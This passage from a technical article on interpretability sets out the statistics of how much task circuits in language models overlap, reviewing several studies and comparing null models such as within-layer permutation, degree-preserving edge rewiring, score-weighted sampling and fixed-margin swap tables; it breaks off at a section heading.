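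Attribution scores often have a heavy tail, meaning that a few values are far larger than the rest. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that patching attention heads one at a time had little or no effect on the answer for most heads, and a large effect for only a handful in the middle layers. Patching these together recovered most of the change in behaviour, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

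Neurons also differ widely in importance. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for their importance to subject-verb agreement. On phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at the last word had a score of 0.52, the tenth 0.20 and the 22nd 0.10. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce its behaviour on agreement almost perfectly.

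A heavy tail on one task raises the overlap with another only if the same components are in both tails. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports early evidence that they often are, from removing heads one at a time from a translation model and from the language model BERT. The damage each removal did on one data set had a correlation above 0.5 with the damage it did on a data set from a different domain. Both data sets tested the same task, however, so this shows that importance carries over to new text but leaves open whether it carries over to new tasks.

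*ALPS* (2025), which ranks heads to fine-tune only the most important ones, comes closer to a test across tasks. Some heads were in the top 10% for all three of general instructions, mathematics and code, although the mathematics list differed more from the other two. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) lists the top 20% of heads for reproducing memorized text from each of several domains. Overlap was mostly limited, but about 1.4% of the heads in OLMo 3 32B were important for every domain. If the lists were independent, only about 0.03% of heads (0.2⁵) would be on all of five lists, and fewer still if there were more lists.

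The discovery threshold turns these differences in score into differences in inclusion probability, the chance that a component enters the circuit of a task drawn from a given set. A component that typically scores ten times the threshold will stay in the circuit even if its score varies a lot between tasks, while one near the threshold will enter some circuits and miss others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this pattern across groups of inputs to a single task. Edges shared by all the groups' circuits mostly ranked high enough by EAP-IG score to belong in a circuit of that size, while those in only one group's circuit mostly ranked too low. A different method had selected the circuits, so the EAP-IG scores were an independent check.

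### Expected overlap with unequal probabilities

Suppose that component i enters the first task's circuit with probability pᵢ and the second task's circuit with probability qᵢ, and that the two selections are independent. The component is then in both circuits with probability pᵢqᵢ. Adding up over all N components gives

expected overlap = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Let a = Σ pᵢ and b = Σ qᵢ be the expected sizes of the two circuits. The covariance of p and q across components is the average of pᵢqᵢ minus the product of the averages, a/N and b/N. Rearranging gives

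expected overlap = ab/N + N · cov(p, q)

The first term is the overlap under the uniform null. The second is positive if components likely to enter one circuit are also likely to enter the other. It can be negative, for example if one task relies mainly on early layers and the other on late ones, in which case the circuits overlap less than the uniform null predicts. The formula requires independence only between the two circuits. Selections within a circuit can depend on one another, so it also holds for circuits of fixed size.

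If both tasks come from the same set and nothing else distinguishes them, then p = q and the covariance becomes a variance. For circuits of expected size k,

expected overlap = (k²/N) · (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the inclusion probabilities divided by their mean. A CV of 1 doubles the overlap expected by chance, and a CV of 2 multiplies it by five. This factor cannot exceed N/k, its value when every circuit contains the same k components.

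This formula gives an estimate of how unequal the probabilities must be to explain an observed overlap. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the top 0.1% of neurons for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the average IoU was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Random lists of this length have an expected IoU of 0.05%. An IoU of 3.0% means that two lists share about 5.8% of their neurons, 58 times the level expected under the uniform null.

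Unequal inclusion probabilities alone could explain the excess overlap only if their CV were about 7.6. The selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, but this could account for only a small part of the excess. Confining every list to half of the layers, for example, would only double the chance overlap. Most of the excess must come from differences between neurons in the same layers or from real similarities between tasks in different domains.

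### A constructed example

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, or 700 components. Suppose two circuits each contain 70 components, made up of all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads chosen at random. They share all the MLP blocks and, on average, 42²/672 = 2.6 heads. That makes about 30.6 shared components and an IoU of 30.6/(140 − 30.6) = 0.28. Under the uniform null, they would share 70²/700 = 7 components and have an IoU of 0.05.

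The formula with CV gives the same result. The inclusion probability is 1 for each MLP block and 42/672 = 0.0625 for each head. Across all components, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.03375, so CV² = 0.03375/0.01 = 3.375 and the expected overlap is 7 × (1 + 3.375) ≈ 30.6.

The overlap in this example is about ten standard deviations above the uniform null's mean, and Kuncheva's index would be 0.38, even though nothing in the example is specific to the two tasks.

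The example is close to what Li and Subramani found. When they took the top 10% of this model's components for individual addition problems, the average circuit had 42 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Their larger circuits for the same task also contained every MLP block and filled the remaining places with heads. The table shows the same calculation for those sizes, again with heads chosen at random.

| Circuit size | Heads and MLP blocks | Expected overlap with all MLP blocks in both circuits | Expected overlap under the uniform null | Ratio |
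|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (10%) | 42 and 28 | 30.6 (IoU 0.28) | 7 (IoU 0.05) | 4.4 |
| 140 (20%) | 112 and 28 | 46.7 (IoU 0.20) | 28 (IoU 0.11) | 1.7 |
| 210 (30%) | 182 and 28 | 77.3 (IoU 0.23) | 63 (IoU 0.18) | 1.2 |

Components that are important across tasks inflate the overlap most when circuits are small. Once a circuit includes all the MLP blocks, adding more components dilutes their effect on the overlap.

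### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani used six tasks to test whether circuits are specific to their tasks. Two require calculation: adding two-digit numbers and evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In two others, IOI and CopyColors, the answer is in the prompt. CopyColors is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in a short passage. The last two, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, consist of multiple-choice questions from science exams.

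The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit with their consensus rule, which keeps components that are in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once for heads and MLP blocks and once for MLP neurons. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP computes the gradient through a version of the network with simplified nonlinear steps.

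| Circuits compared | IoU |
|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG, average of all pairs | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP, average of all pairs | about 0.38 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG, any pair in the Gemma 2 models | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, ARC Easy with ARC Challenge | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP, CopyColors with either ARC task | 0.46 to 0.86 |
| Neurons, ARC Easy with ARC Challenge | 0.35 to 0.56 |
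| Neurons, any other pair | at most 0.19 |

Related tasks had the highest overlaps, so the circuits reflect something about the tasks. But for heads and MLP blocks, even tasks as different as addition and science questions overlapped heavily. MLP blocks account for much of this overlap, because they are rare in the models but common in the circuits. The next table gives the MLP blocks' share of the EAP-IG circuits. It also compares the average number of components that two circuits share with the number expected under the uniform null, calculated from the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report.

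| Model | MLP blocks, share of model | MLP blocks, share of circuits | Shared components | Expected under the uniform null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 83–100% | 20 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 11% | 95–100% | 20 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 26–49% | 30 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 4% | 30–47% | 33 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 29–37% | 59 | 8.1 |

The Gemma 2 circuits are nearly the same for every task, mainly because they consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. If we replaced the MLP blocks in each Gemma 2 2B circuit with the same number of randomly chosen ones, two circuits would share about 18 blocks, close to the observed overlap of 20 components.

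The circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical, although evaluating a logical expression and working out who received a gift seem to have little in common. This overlap is less surprising given that the two Gemma models could barely do Boolean Logic, answering 64% and 57% of the true-or-false questions correctly when guessing would give 50%. A circuit for a task that the model cannot do may contain little besides generally important components.

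In the Llama model, MLP blocks explain less of the overlap. The addition circuit contains all 28 blocks, so it shares every block that another circuit contains, about 18 per circuit on average. It shares an average of 26 components with each other circuit, so about 8 of the shared components are heads. If heads were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be 1.7 heads. Some heads must therefore also be important for many tasks, unless addition has something more specific in common with the other tasks.

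Six random circuits of the same sizes would almost never share even one component, but this model's six circuits share 17 (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One of the three heads, 15.18, sends 74% of its attention to the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads do. Much of that attention goes to whatever the question is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean Logic and the names in IOI. The head seems to find relevant words across tasks, but the evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task.

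### The MLP backbone

Hanna and colleagues studied circuits for formal and functional language tasks. Every circuit also contained every MLP block, but the circuits overlapped much less. The edges common to all the circuits were mostly between MLP blocks and spanned the full depth of the models, so they were not just an early stage that processes the input. Hanna and colleagues called this shared network an "MLP backbone".

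Excluding the backbone shrank every circuit to half its size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile with a backbone made up only of edges common to all circuits, because those edges would then make up at least half of each circuit. If the larger of two circuits had b edges, the two would share at least b/2 edges and their union would contain at most 3b/2, so every pair would have an IoU of at least 1/3, well above the median of 0.11.

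The number of available edges supports the same conclusion. Llama-3 8B, one of the five models, has about 1.59 million edges, counted by the method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 Small. Only 496 of these connect two MLP blocks. A circuit with 0.71% of the edges, the average size for subject-verb agreement, would have about 11,300, so MLP-to-MLP edges could make up at most 4% of it. Hanna and colleagues probably removed the shared components along with all the edges attached to them. About 65,000 edges in Llama-3 8B start or end at an MLP block, more than enough to fill half a circuit. If so, edges attached to MLP blocks make up much of each circuit but overlap between tasks only slightly more than other edges do.

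This helps explain why the two studies give such different impressions. Li and Subramani count components, so 20 shared MLP blocks make up a third of a 60-component circuit. Hanna and colleagues count edges, and the same shared blocks guarantee very little edge overlap because each circuit may connect to them through different edges.

Circuit size also matters. Most pairs of tasks also had a low IoU when Hanna and colleagues compared node circuits. These circuits contained about 25% of the model on average, versus roughly 10% in the study by Li and Subramani. In Llama-3 8B, a 25% circuit would have 264 components, of which at most 32 could be MLP blocks. If both circuits included all 32 and their heads were chosen at random, the expected IoU would rise only from 0.14 to 0.19. The two studies also used different tasks and rules for choosing circuit size, so the choice between components and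 edges may not explain the whole difference.

A circuit built from edges can include every MLP block even when it has few edges. In *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025), one EAP-IG circuit in a 12-layer model has just 200 edges but includes all 12 MLP blocks and 27 heads.

### Why some components score highly on every task

The simplest explanation is that many tasks need what these components do. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may store knowledge, turn tokens into more useful representations and adjust information about position. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), for example, removing the MLP block in layer 9 cut performance by more than 90% on three tasks that involve continuing a sequence, such as a series of numerals or number words. Removing any one of four attention heads cut it by more than 20% on all three. But the tasks are so similar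 that the results cannot show whether these components are specific to sequence tasks or useful for language in general.

Heads can also be important without being specific to the task used to find them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a search for the heads that GPT-2 Small needs to copy text. Removing the top five did more damage than removing random heads or other heads from the same layers, including on data not used to choose them, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was not robust.

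Sometimes the scoring method causes the overlap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* scores a head by how much its output differs between two kinds of prompt, such as prompts that invite sycophancy and prompts that don't. The score measures the length of that difference but not its effect on the answer. A head with large output weights can therefore score highly on both sycophancy and lying even if later layers use little of what it adds.

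Hanna and colleagues raise a similar concern about neurons. Some neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so a method that looks for differences in activation tends to select them. Even storing these neurons' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so they are evidently important to the model in general. Their high scores are misleading only as evidence about a particular task.

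The choice of task measure can have a similar effect. Hanna and colleagues mostly compared the right answer with a wrong one, which cancels out the effect of any component that raises both equally. Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the right answer, which also rises when a component makes all the plausible answers more likely. General-purpose components may therefore have scored higher in their study. The attribution method matters too, since MLP blocks made up at most 62% of any Gemma 2 circuit under RelP.

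A scoring method can also hide general importance. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, scores each head relative to its own average contribution across tasks. The top 20% of heads by this score overlapped little for many pairs of tasks. But no head can be above its own average on every task, so this scoring lowers the overlap.

A faulty way of disabling heads could also create overlap if it picked out the same wrong heads on every task. In the GPT-2 Small study, a faulty method gave effects almost uncorrelated with those from the corrected method (r = 0.06), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

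The third reason some units score high across tasks is that they are large enough to contain parts used by many different tasks. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. The neuron circuit for addition in that model has about 900 neurons, or roughly 33 per block if they are evenly spread. Two tasks could therefore use entirely different neurons and still both depend on all 28 blocks. Attention heads are smaller, but they can also carry several signals at once.

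Comparing an MLP block with a single head is therefore somewhat unfair. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of 50 small transformers trained on a number theory problem, the second layer's MLP block contributed 7.5 times as much to the output as individual heads did. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the first layer's MLP block contributed only about 2.3 times as much as a head. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, in one network, counting whole heads instead of the 64 channels inside each one increased attention's apparent share of the credit by two thirds.

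Smaller units reduce this effect, and the low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that large units explain much of the overlap between MLP blocks. But some neurons are also more likely to be selected than others. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neuron circuit for addition shares an average of 51 neurons with the circuits for the other tasks. The IoU is low, at about 0.02, but the uniform null predicts only 9 shared neurons.

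## Null models that preserve layer, component type, connections or general importance

The uniform null treats every component alike, so overlap that comes from generally important components can look like sharing between two particular tasks. A constrained null reduces this problem by preserving some features of the real circuits and randomizing the rest. Ecologists use many null models of this kind to study which species live together. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, explains that the null hypothesis is only that a community's structure is random with respect to the mechanism under test. A null model must leave out that mechanism but can include any other structure that the data justify.

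The table lists six constrained nulls, roughly from the weakest to the strictest. All of them also preserve circuit size, at least on average.

| Null model | What it preserves | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation within layers | Each circuit's number of units in each layer | Within a layer, the two circuits select units independently |
| Matching by component type | Each circuit's number of heads, MLP blocks and so on | Within a type, the two circuits select units independently |
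| Edge rewiring | Each component's number of incoming and outgoing edges | The circuits share no more edges than these numbers imply |
| Score-weighted sampling | Differences in attribution score | The circuits share no more units than their scores imply |
| Inclusion probabilities from other tasks | How often other tasks' circuits contain each component | The two tasks share no more than general importance implies |
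| Fixed margins | The exact number of circuits that contain each component | No pair of tasks shares unusually much, given these totals |

The choice of null model can matter a lot. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), contain 24 heads each and share 12. The uniform null predicts 24²/384 = 1.5 shared heads, so 12 looks like strong evidence that the overlap exceeds chance.

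### Permutation within layers

Circuits often draw most of their heads from the same few layers. A null model can account for this by keeping each circuit's number of heads in every layer but choosing the heads at random within the layer. Shuffling one circuit and holding the other fixed is enough. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much overlap as the real circuits, with 1 added to both the number of such shuffles and the total so that the p-value is never zero.

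If the circuits have aₗ and bₗ units in layer l, and that layer has Nₗ units, then

expected overlap = Σ aₗbₗ / Nₗ

Suppose both circuits in the example have four heads in each of the same six layers. Each of these layers contributes 4 × 4/16 = 1 shared head on average, so the expected overlap is 6 instead of 1.5. The observed overlap of 12 is still about three standard deviations above the mean, but half of it can be explained by the circuits using the same layers.

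An excess under this null shows that the circuits favour the same heads within layers, but not why, because heads that matter for every task would produce the same excess as heads that matter only for these two.

### Heads for sycophancy and lying

Of the papers considered here, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* makes the most extensive use of a layer-preserving null for shared heads. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The sycophancy prompts give a user's answer to a quiz question and ask, "Am I correct?" The lying prompts ask whether a statement containing an answer is true or false, so the model does not have to lie. Both tasks contrast wrong answers with right ones, but they use different quiz questions, which prevents the same names and facts from creating overlap.

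The researchers used 200 pairs of prompts per task. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over the prompts with wrong answers and over those with right answers. They then took the difference, multiplied it by the head's output weights W_O, and measured the length of the result:

score = ‖W_O(v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the two averages before multiplication by the output weights. The researchers call this the "write-norm" score. They ranked the heads separately for each task and compared the top k, with k set by the square-root rule described earlier.

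They also ranked heads in seven models for a third task, instructed lying, in which one prompt tells the model to assert something false and the comparison prompt tells it to answer honestly.

| Model | k | Shared by sycophancy and lying | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying | p within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19 | 11 (58%) | – | < 0.0001 |
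| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) | < 0.0001 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 21 (66%) | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 23 (72%) | 20 (62%) | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39 | 26 (67%) | – | < 0.0001 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51 | 30 (59%) | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 48 (67%) | – | < 0.0001 |
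| Llama 3.1 70B | 72 | 57 (79%) | – | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) | < 0.0001 |

The main panel has twelve models. Llama 3.3 70B is an additional version of Llama 3.1 70B with different later training. Across the twelve, sycophancy and lying share 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. The p-values for this overlap come from 10,000 shuffles within layers. This test covered eight models and did not include Phi-4, which has the lowest overlap.

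These p-values show that layer clustering does not explain all of the overlap, but it could explain part of it. The accompanying ratios, from 10 to 56 times chance, do not show how much, because they still use the uniform null's expected overlap of k²/N. If both lists in Gemma 2 2B contained three heads from each of the same five layers, which have eight heads each, random choice within layers would produce 5 × 9/8 = 5.6 shared heads on average, about five times the uniform figure. Sharing 13 would still be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.000005), but layer clustering would account for more than two fifths of the overlap.

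The uniform null can fail badly when one layer dominates the ranking, as in Gemma 3 27B, a model outside the panel. Heads in its first layer have outputs about 100 times as large as those of heads elsewhere. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for lying have eight in common, which is 70.5 times the number expected under the uniform null. But if both lists came entirely from the first layer, which has 32 heads, lists chosen at random would share 15²/32 = 7.0 heads on average, so eight would be unremarkable. The researchers excluded this model from their analysis of individual heads because the top heads' outputs for the two tasks pointed in almost unrelated directions.

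The study also used other tasks as controls. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the lying task with another question-answering task that still required judging correctness left the overlap with sycophancy at 13 of 15 heads. Removing the judgment of correctness reduced the overlap to five heads. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic overlapped at 4 to 7 times chance, compared with a reported 12 to 25 times for tasks involving correctness.

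This is better evidence than the layer test that the overlap is related to correctness, because heads that matter for everything should also appear in the controls. But Gemma 2 2B cannot exceed 13.9 times chance even with identical lists, so the upper end of the 12-to-25 range must come from larger models. The overlap between instructed lying and sycophancy is 5.5 times chance in Gemma 2 2B and 7.0 times in Gemma 2 9B, no higher than for the unrelated controls. In those two models, the counts do not support the study's view that the same set of heads serves all three tasks.

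Large output weights could also cause overlap, since they raise a head's score on every task. In six models, the researchers compared the effect of switching off the shared heads with that of switching off random heads whose output weights were equally large. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit difference changed by 3.91 for the shared heads, 0.61 for the matched heads and 0.22 for ordinary random heads. In Mistral 7B the contrast was much weaker, at 0.45 against 0.31.

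Removing the shared heads therefore has a larger effect than their output weights alone would predict. But this control doesn't measure how much overlap large weights would produce. One could estimate that by shuffling the lists among heads with similar output weights.

Rankings based on activation patching avoid much of the problem, because patching measures a head's effect on the answer. When the researchers compared the top 15 heads by this measure, the two tasks shared 10 in Gemma 2 2B, 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the write-norm lists had shared 21 of 32. Three is still above the 0.22 that the uniform null predicts. The study reports this as 2.8 times chance, but its formula gives 13.7. The patching lists are shorter, so the cutoff may explain part of the drop in Llama, but much of the write-norm overlap in that model may consist of heads with large outputs and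 little effect on the answer.

### Matching by component type

Matching by type draws heads only from heads and MLP blocks only from MLP blocks, to allow for the MLP blocks that most circuits contain. The formula for layers applies, with types in place of layers.

A researcher can also match on type and layer together. A standard transformer has only one MLP block per layer, so every shuffled circuit contains the same MLP blocks as the real one, and only the heads can show more overlap than expected by chance. This null model is appropriate for a claim about heads, but it cannot test a claim about shared MLP blocks.

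Matching by type and layer is also far from matching by general importance. Sheng and Fu provide evidence of this from their models that predict steps in formal proofs. For proofs that combine several rules, they kept only certain components active and measured how many of the model's correct predictions survived. In the ordinary model, the most compact type of circuit gave these results:

- Circuits for the rules that the proof needed preserved 93% of the predictions.
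- Circuits for other rules preserved 77%.
- Random circuits of the same size, with the same layers and component types, preserved 30%.

The circuits for the wrong rules did far better than the random ones, so they must contain many components that are useful across these tasks. Layer and type did not account for that usefulness. The tasks all have the same format, which probably explains some of the gap, and tasks that differ more might share fewer useful components.

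In a separate analysis, Sheng and Fu applied the same approach to individual weights. They first chose a weight matrix with probability proportional to its total attribution, then chose a position in it at random. This preserves the importance of each matrix but not of particular weights. Both the real and the random top-ten lists had an average overlap of zero. With so many weights and such short lists, the comparison could detect only very strong agreement.

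### Rewiring edges while keeping connection counts

Edge circuits need a different null, because a random set of edges usually does not form a working path through the network. Degree-preserving rewiring, a standard method in network science, starts from the real circuit:

1. Pick two of its edges at random, u → v and x → y.
2. Propose replacing them with u → y and x → v.
3. Accept the change only if both new edges exist in the full network and neither is already in the circuit.
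4. Repeat many times, counting failed attempts as steps.

The third step prevents edges from running backwards through the layers. If the graph has separate inputs for a head's queries, keys and values, the new edges should also connect to the same kinds of input as the edges they replace.

Each swap preserves every component's in-degree and out-degree, the numbers of edges entering and leaving it. If every component in the real circuit other than the input and the logits has at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, the same is true after any number of swaps. Because edges never run backwards, following them forward from any component must end at the logits, and following them back must end at the input. Every component in a rewired circuit therefore lies on a path from the input to the logits, whereas a uniform draw of edges usually produces dead ends.

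Rewiring does not change the components, so node overlap is the same in every rewired circuit and this null model is useful only for edge overlap. It tests whether two circuits share more connections than their components' degrees would imply.

A null model that preserves degrees can change how we interpret the raw overlap. In the earlier example of two circuits on the same four components, one has the edges w → y and x → z and the other has w → z and x → y. They share no edges, but only two arrangements are possible with these degrees, so one chosen at random would match the other circuit half the time and share no edges with it half the time. An edge overlap of zero is therefore not evidence that the circuits share fewer edges than expected by chance.

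A simpler null draws heads at random, weighted by their connection counts. Sheng and Fu gave each head one ticket per selected connection, drew up to ten tickets for each model, and compared the heads drawn. For proofs that both models solved, this raised the average IoU of the random lists from 0.20 to 0.25. That was far below the observed 0.67 because the null did not reproduce the tie-breaking by head number.

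### Sampling weighted by score

A null model can preserve importance directly by using attribution scores. The researcher draws units one at a time, without replacement, with probability proportional to their scores, so high-scoring units appear in most of the random circuits, as they do in the real ones.

If there are only two weights, the overlap follows Wallenius's noncentral hypergeometric distribution. In terms of the urn that describes the uniform null, black balls (the units in the first circuit) are now ω times as likely to be drawn as white ones. When a black and b balls are drawn from N, the mean overlap μ approximately satisfies

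1 − μ/a = (1 − (b − μ)/(N − a))^ω

With ω = 1, this gives the uniform result, ab/N. For two circuits of 70 components in a network of 700, the expected overlap is 7. If the components in the first circuit are five times as likely to be drawn as the others, it rises to about 23.

GOseq, a method for analysing RNA sequencing data, uses this distribution to test whether genes in a functional category are overrepresented among genes whose activity has changed. Longer genes produce more sequence fragments, which makes a change easier to detect, so a category full of long genes can look overrepresented for no biological reason. GOseq estimates how the chance of detection depends on length, then divides the average chance inside the category by the average outside it to get ω. In a circuit comparison, the first circuit corresponds to the category, and general importance corresponds to gene length.

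Sheng and Fu used weighted sampling with a separate weight for each unit. They applied it to their comparison of the top ten groups of connections in an ordinary and a sparse model, but the method also suits two tasks in one model. They built the baseline as follows:

1. Pool every group that appeared on any of the real top-ten lists.
2. Draw a random list for each model, weighting groups by that model's scores.
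3. Give a group that was not among a model's candidates the lowest weight reported for that model.
4. Average the IoU over all 16 comparisons, and repeat the procedure 2,000 times.

| | Problems both models solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed IoU | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Uniform draw from the pool | 0.126 (p = 0.04) | 0.117 (p = 0.10) |
| Score-weighted draw from the pool | 0.155 (p = 0.32) | 0.137 (p = 0.39) |

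The score-weighted baseline accounts for nearly four fifths of the excess over the uniform draw, and the rest is well within chance. For other sparse models, overlap with the ordinary model on solved problems did not match the score-weighted baseline as closely (0.287 against 0.215, 0.326 against 0.186, and 0.167 against 0.109). The close match is therefore specific to the main comparison, in which 75% of the sparse model's weights are zero.

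This baseline is strict in that its weights come from the circuits under comparison. If both models gave high scores to the same groups because they used the same mechanism, the random lists would overlap for that reason too. The result shows that the scores are enough to explain the overlap, but not that the models have nothing specific in common. Sheng and Fu caution that failing to reject a null model does not show equivalence.

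The baseline is also lenient because weighted sampling only makes the highest-scoring group more likely to be selected, while a top-ten rule always selects it. Two models with identical scores would have identical real lists but different random ones, so the test would show excess overlap. An alternative is to shuffle units among others with similar scores, but close matches can be scarce. In one case, Sheng and Fu could match only 12,023 of 53,950 components by type, layer and score for a removal experiment.

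### Inclusion probabilities from other tasks

Circuits for other tasks provide a measure of general importance that does not depend on the two tasks under comparison. To compare tasks A and B, a researcher can use the following procedure:

1. Find circuits for M other tasks with the same method and discovery threshold.
2. Count how many of these circuits contain component i, call the number cᵢ, and estimate its inclusion probability as (cᵢ + ½)/(M + 1).
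3. Adjust the probabilities so that they add up to the size of A's circuit, and do the same separately for B.
4. Draw many pairs of circuits independently from these probabilities and compare their overlaps with the real one.

The added half gives a nonzero probability to components missing from all the other circuits. This correction is minor for heads but can dominate for edges. With eight other tasks, every edge missing from all their circuits would start with a probability of 0.056. If GPT-2 Small had 30,000 such edges, about 1,700 of them would be expected to be selected, which is more edges than many whole circuits contain. Edge comparisons therefore need a smaller correction, many more tasks, or probabilities averaged over groups of similar edges.

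In the GPT-2 Medium example, suppose that the other tasks' circuits also concentrate on the same six layers, which have 96 heads in all. Eight of these heads each have an inclusion probability of 0.9, and the other 88 share the remaining selections equally, with a probability of 0.19 each. The expected overlap is then

8 × 0.9² + 88 × 0.19² ≈ 9.7

The chance of sharing at least 12 heads is about 19%. This overlap is therefore unremarkable, although it seemed overwhelming under the uniform null and strong under the layer null.

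The result depends on which other tasks supply the probabilities. In GPT-2 Medium, mover heads copy the answer from the prompt on both IOI and Colored Objects. If most of the other tasks also involve copying, mover heads will have high inclusion probabilities, and the null will predict that the two circuits share them. If the other tasks involve arithmetic or stored facts, the same heads may count as excess overlap. Either set of tasks is acceptable, but they test different claims. The number of tasks also matters. Li and Subramani studied six, which leaves four for any pair, so a component's count could take only five values.

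### Fixing both margins of the task-by-component table

A study with many tasks can also preserve the exact number of circuits that contain each component. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use tables to record which species live on which islands. In 1979, Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff proposed comparing these tables with random ones that have the same row and column totals, called margins. In a circuit table, the rows are tasks, the columns are components, and a 1 means the task's circuit contains the component.

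| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Task B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Task C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Task D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Circuits containing the head | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

The swap algorithm picks two rows and two columns at random. If the four cells where they meet have 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other, it exchanges the 1s and 0s. In the table, task B contains head 3 but not head 4, and task C contains head 4 but not head 3. After the swap, B contains heads 1, 2 and 4, and C contains heads 1, 3 and 5. Every circuit still has three heads, and every head still appears in the same number of circuits.

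The number of possible swaps differs from table to table, so counting only successful swaps would sample some tables too often. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, used a version called the trial swap, which also counts failed attempts and gives every possible table the same probability. They saved 1,000 tables, attempting a million swaps before each one. They also forbade swaps that would move a bird species to a group of islands where nobody had recorded it. For circuits, a similar restriction that allows swaps only between heads in the same layer also preserves each circuit's number of heads in every layer.

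The fixed margins have an important consequence, which follows from a short proof. Let cᵢ be the number of circuits that contain component i. The component adds one shared unit to every pair of those circuits, and there are cᵢ(cᵢ − 1)/2 such pairs. Adding up over all components gives

total pairwise overlap = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1)/2

The right-hand side depends only on the column totals. Every random table has the same column totals as the real one, so the total overlap and the average number of units shared by two circuits are also the same. In the example, head 1 contributes 4 × 3/2 = 6 and the other four heads contribute 1 each, for a total of 10. The six pairs of tasks share 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 heads before the swap, and 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 after it.

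A fixed-margin null therefore cannot show whether overall sharing is high. The p-value for the total overlap is always 1, however much the circuits have in common. The stability measure Φ of Nogueira and colleagues is also constant, because it depends only on the component totals and the average circuit size. The mean IoU changes, from 0.47 to 0.40 in the example, because IoU rises more than proportionally with the number of shared units, so the mean is higher when the sharing is concentrated in a few pairs.

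The null can show which pairs of tasks share unusually many heads. Since head 1 belongs to every circuit, only the other four heads can move, and there are 90 possible tables. By symmetry, each pair of tasks shares 10/6 = 1.67 heads on average. Tasks A and B have identical circuits in six of the 90 tables, so their overlap of three heads has a p-value of 0.07. In all six, C and D are identical too. An unusually high overlap for one pair always means a lower overlap for another, so the p-values for different pairs are not independent.

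A test can also use the spread of the overlaps, measured for example by the sum of their squares, which is 22 in the original table and 18 after the swap. In the Vanuatu bird data that Connor and Simberloff first analysed, the corresponding figure is higher than in any of 1,000 random tables with the same margins, even though the average number of islands shared by two species is the same in all of them.

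With only two circuits, the method can't test overlap, because the shared components are exactly those with a column total of 2, so every random table has the same overlap. Merullo and colleagues would have needed circuits for more tasks to use it to test IOI against Colored Objects. Even with many tasks, a component in all or none of the circuits stays that way in every random table. If most circuits consist of the same MLP blocks, few other tables are possible, and the test has little chance of detecting anything.

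### The dispute over conditioning

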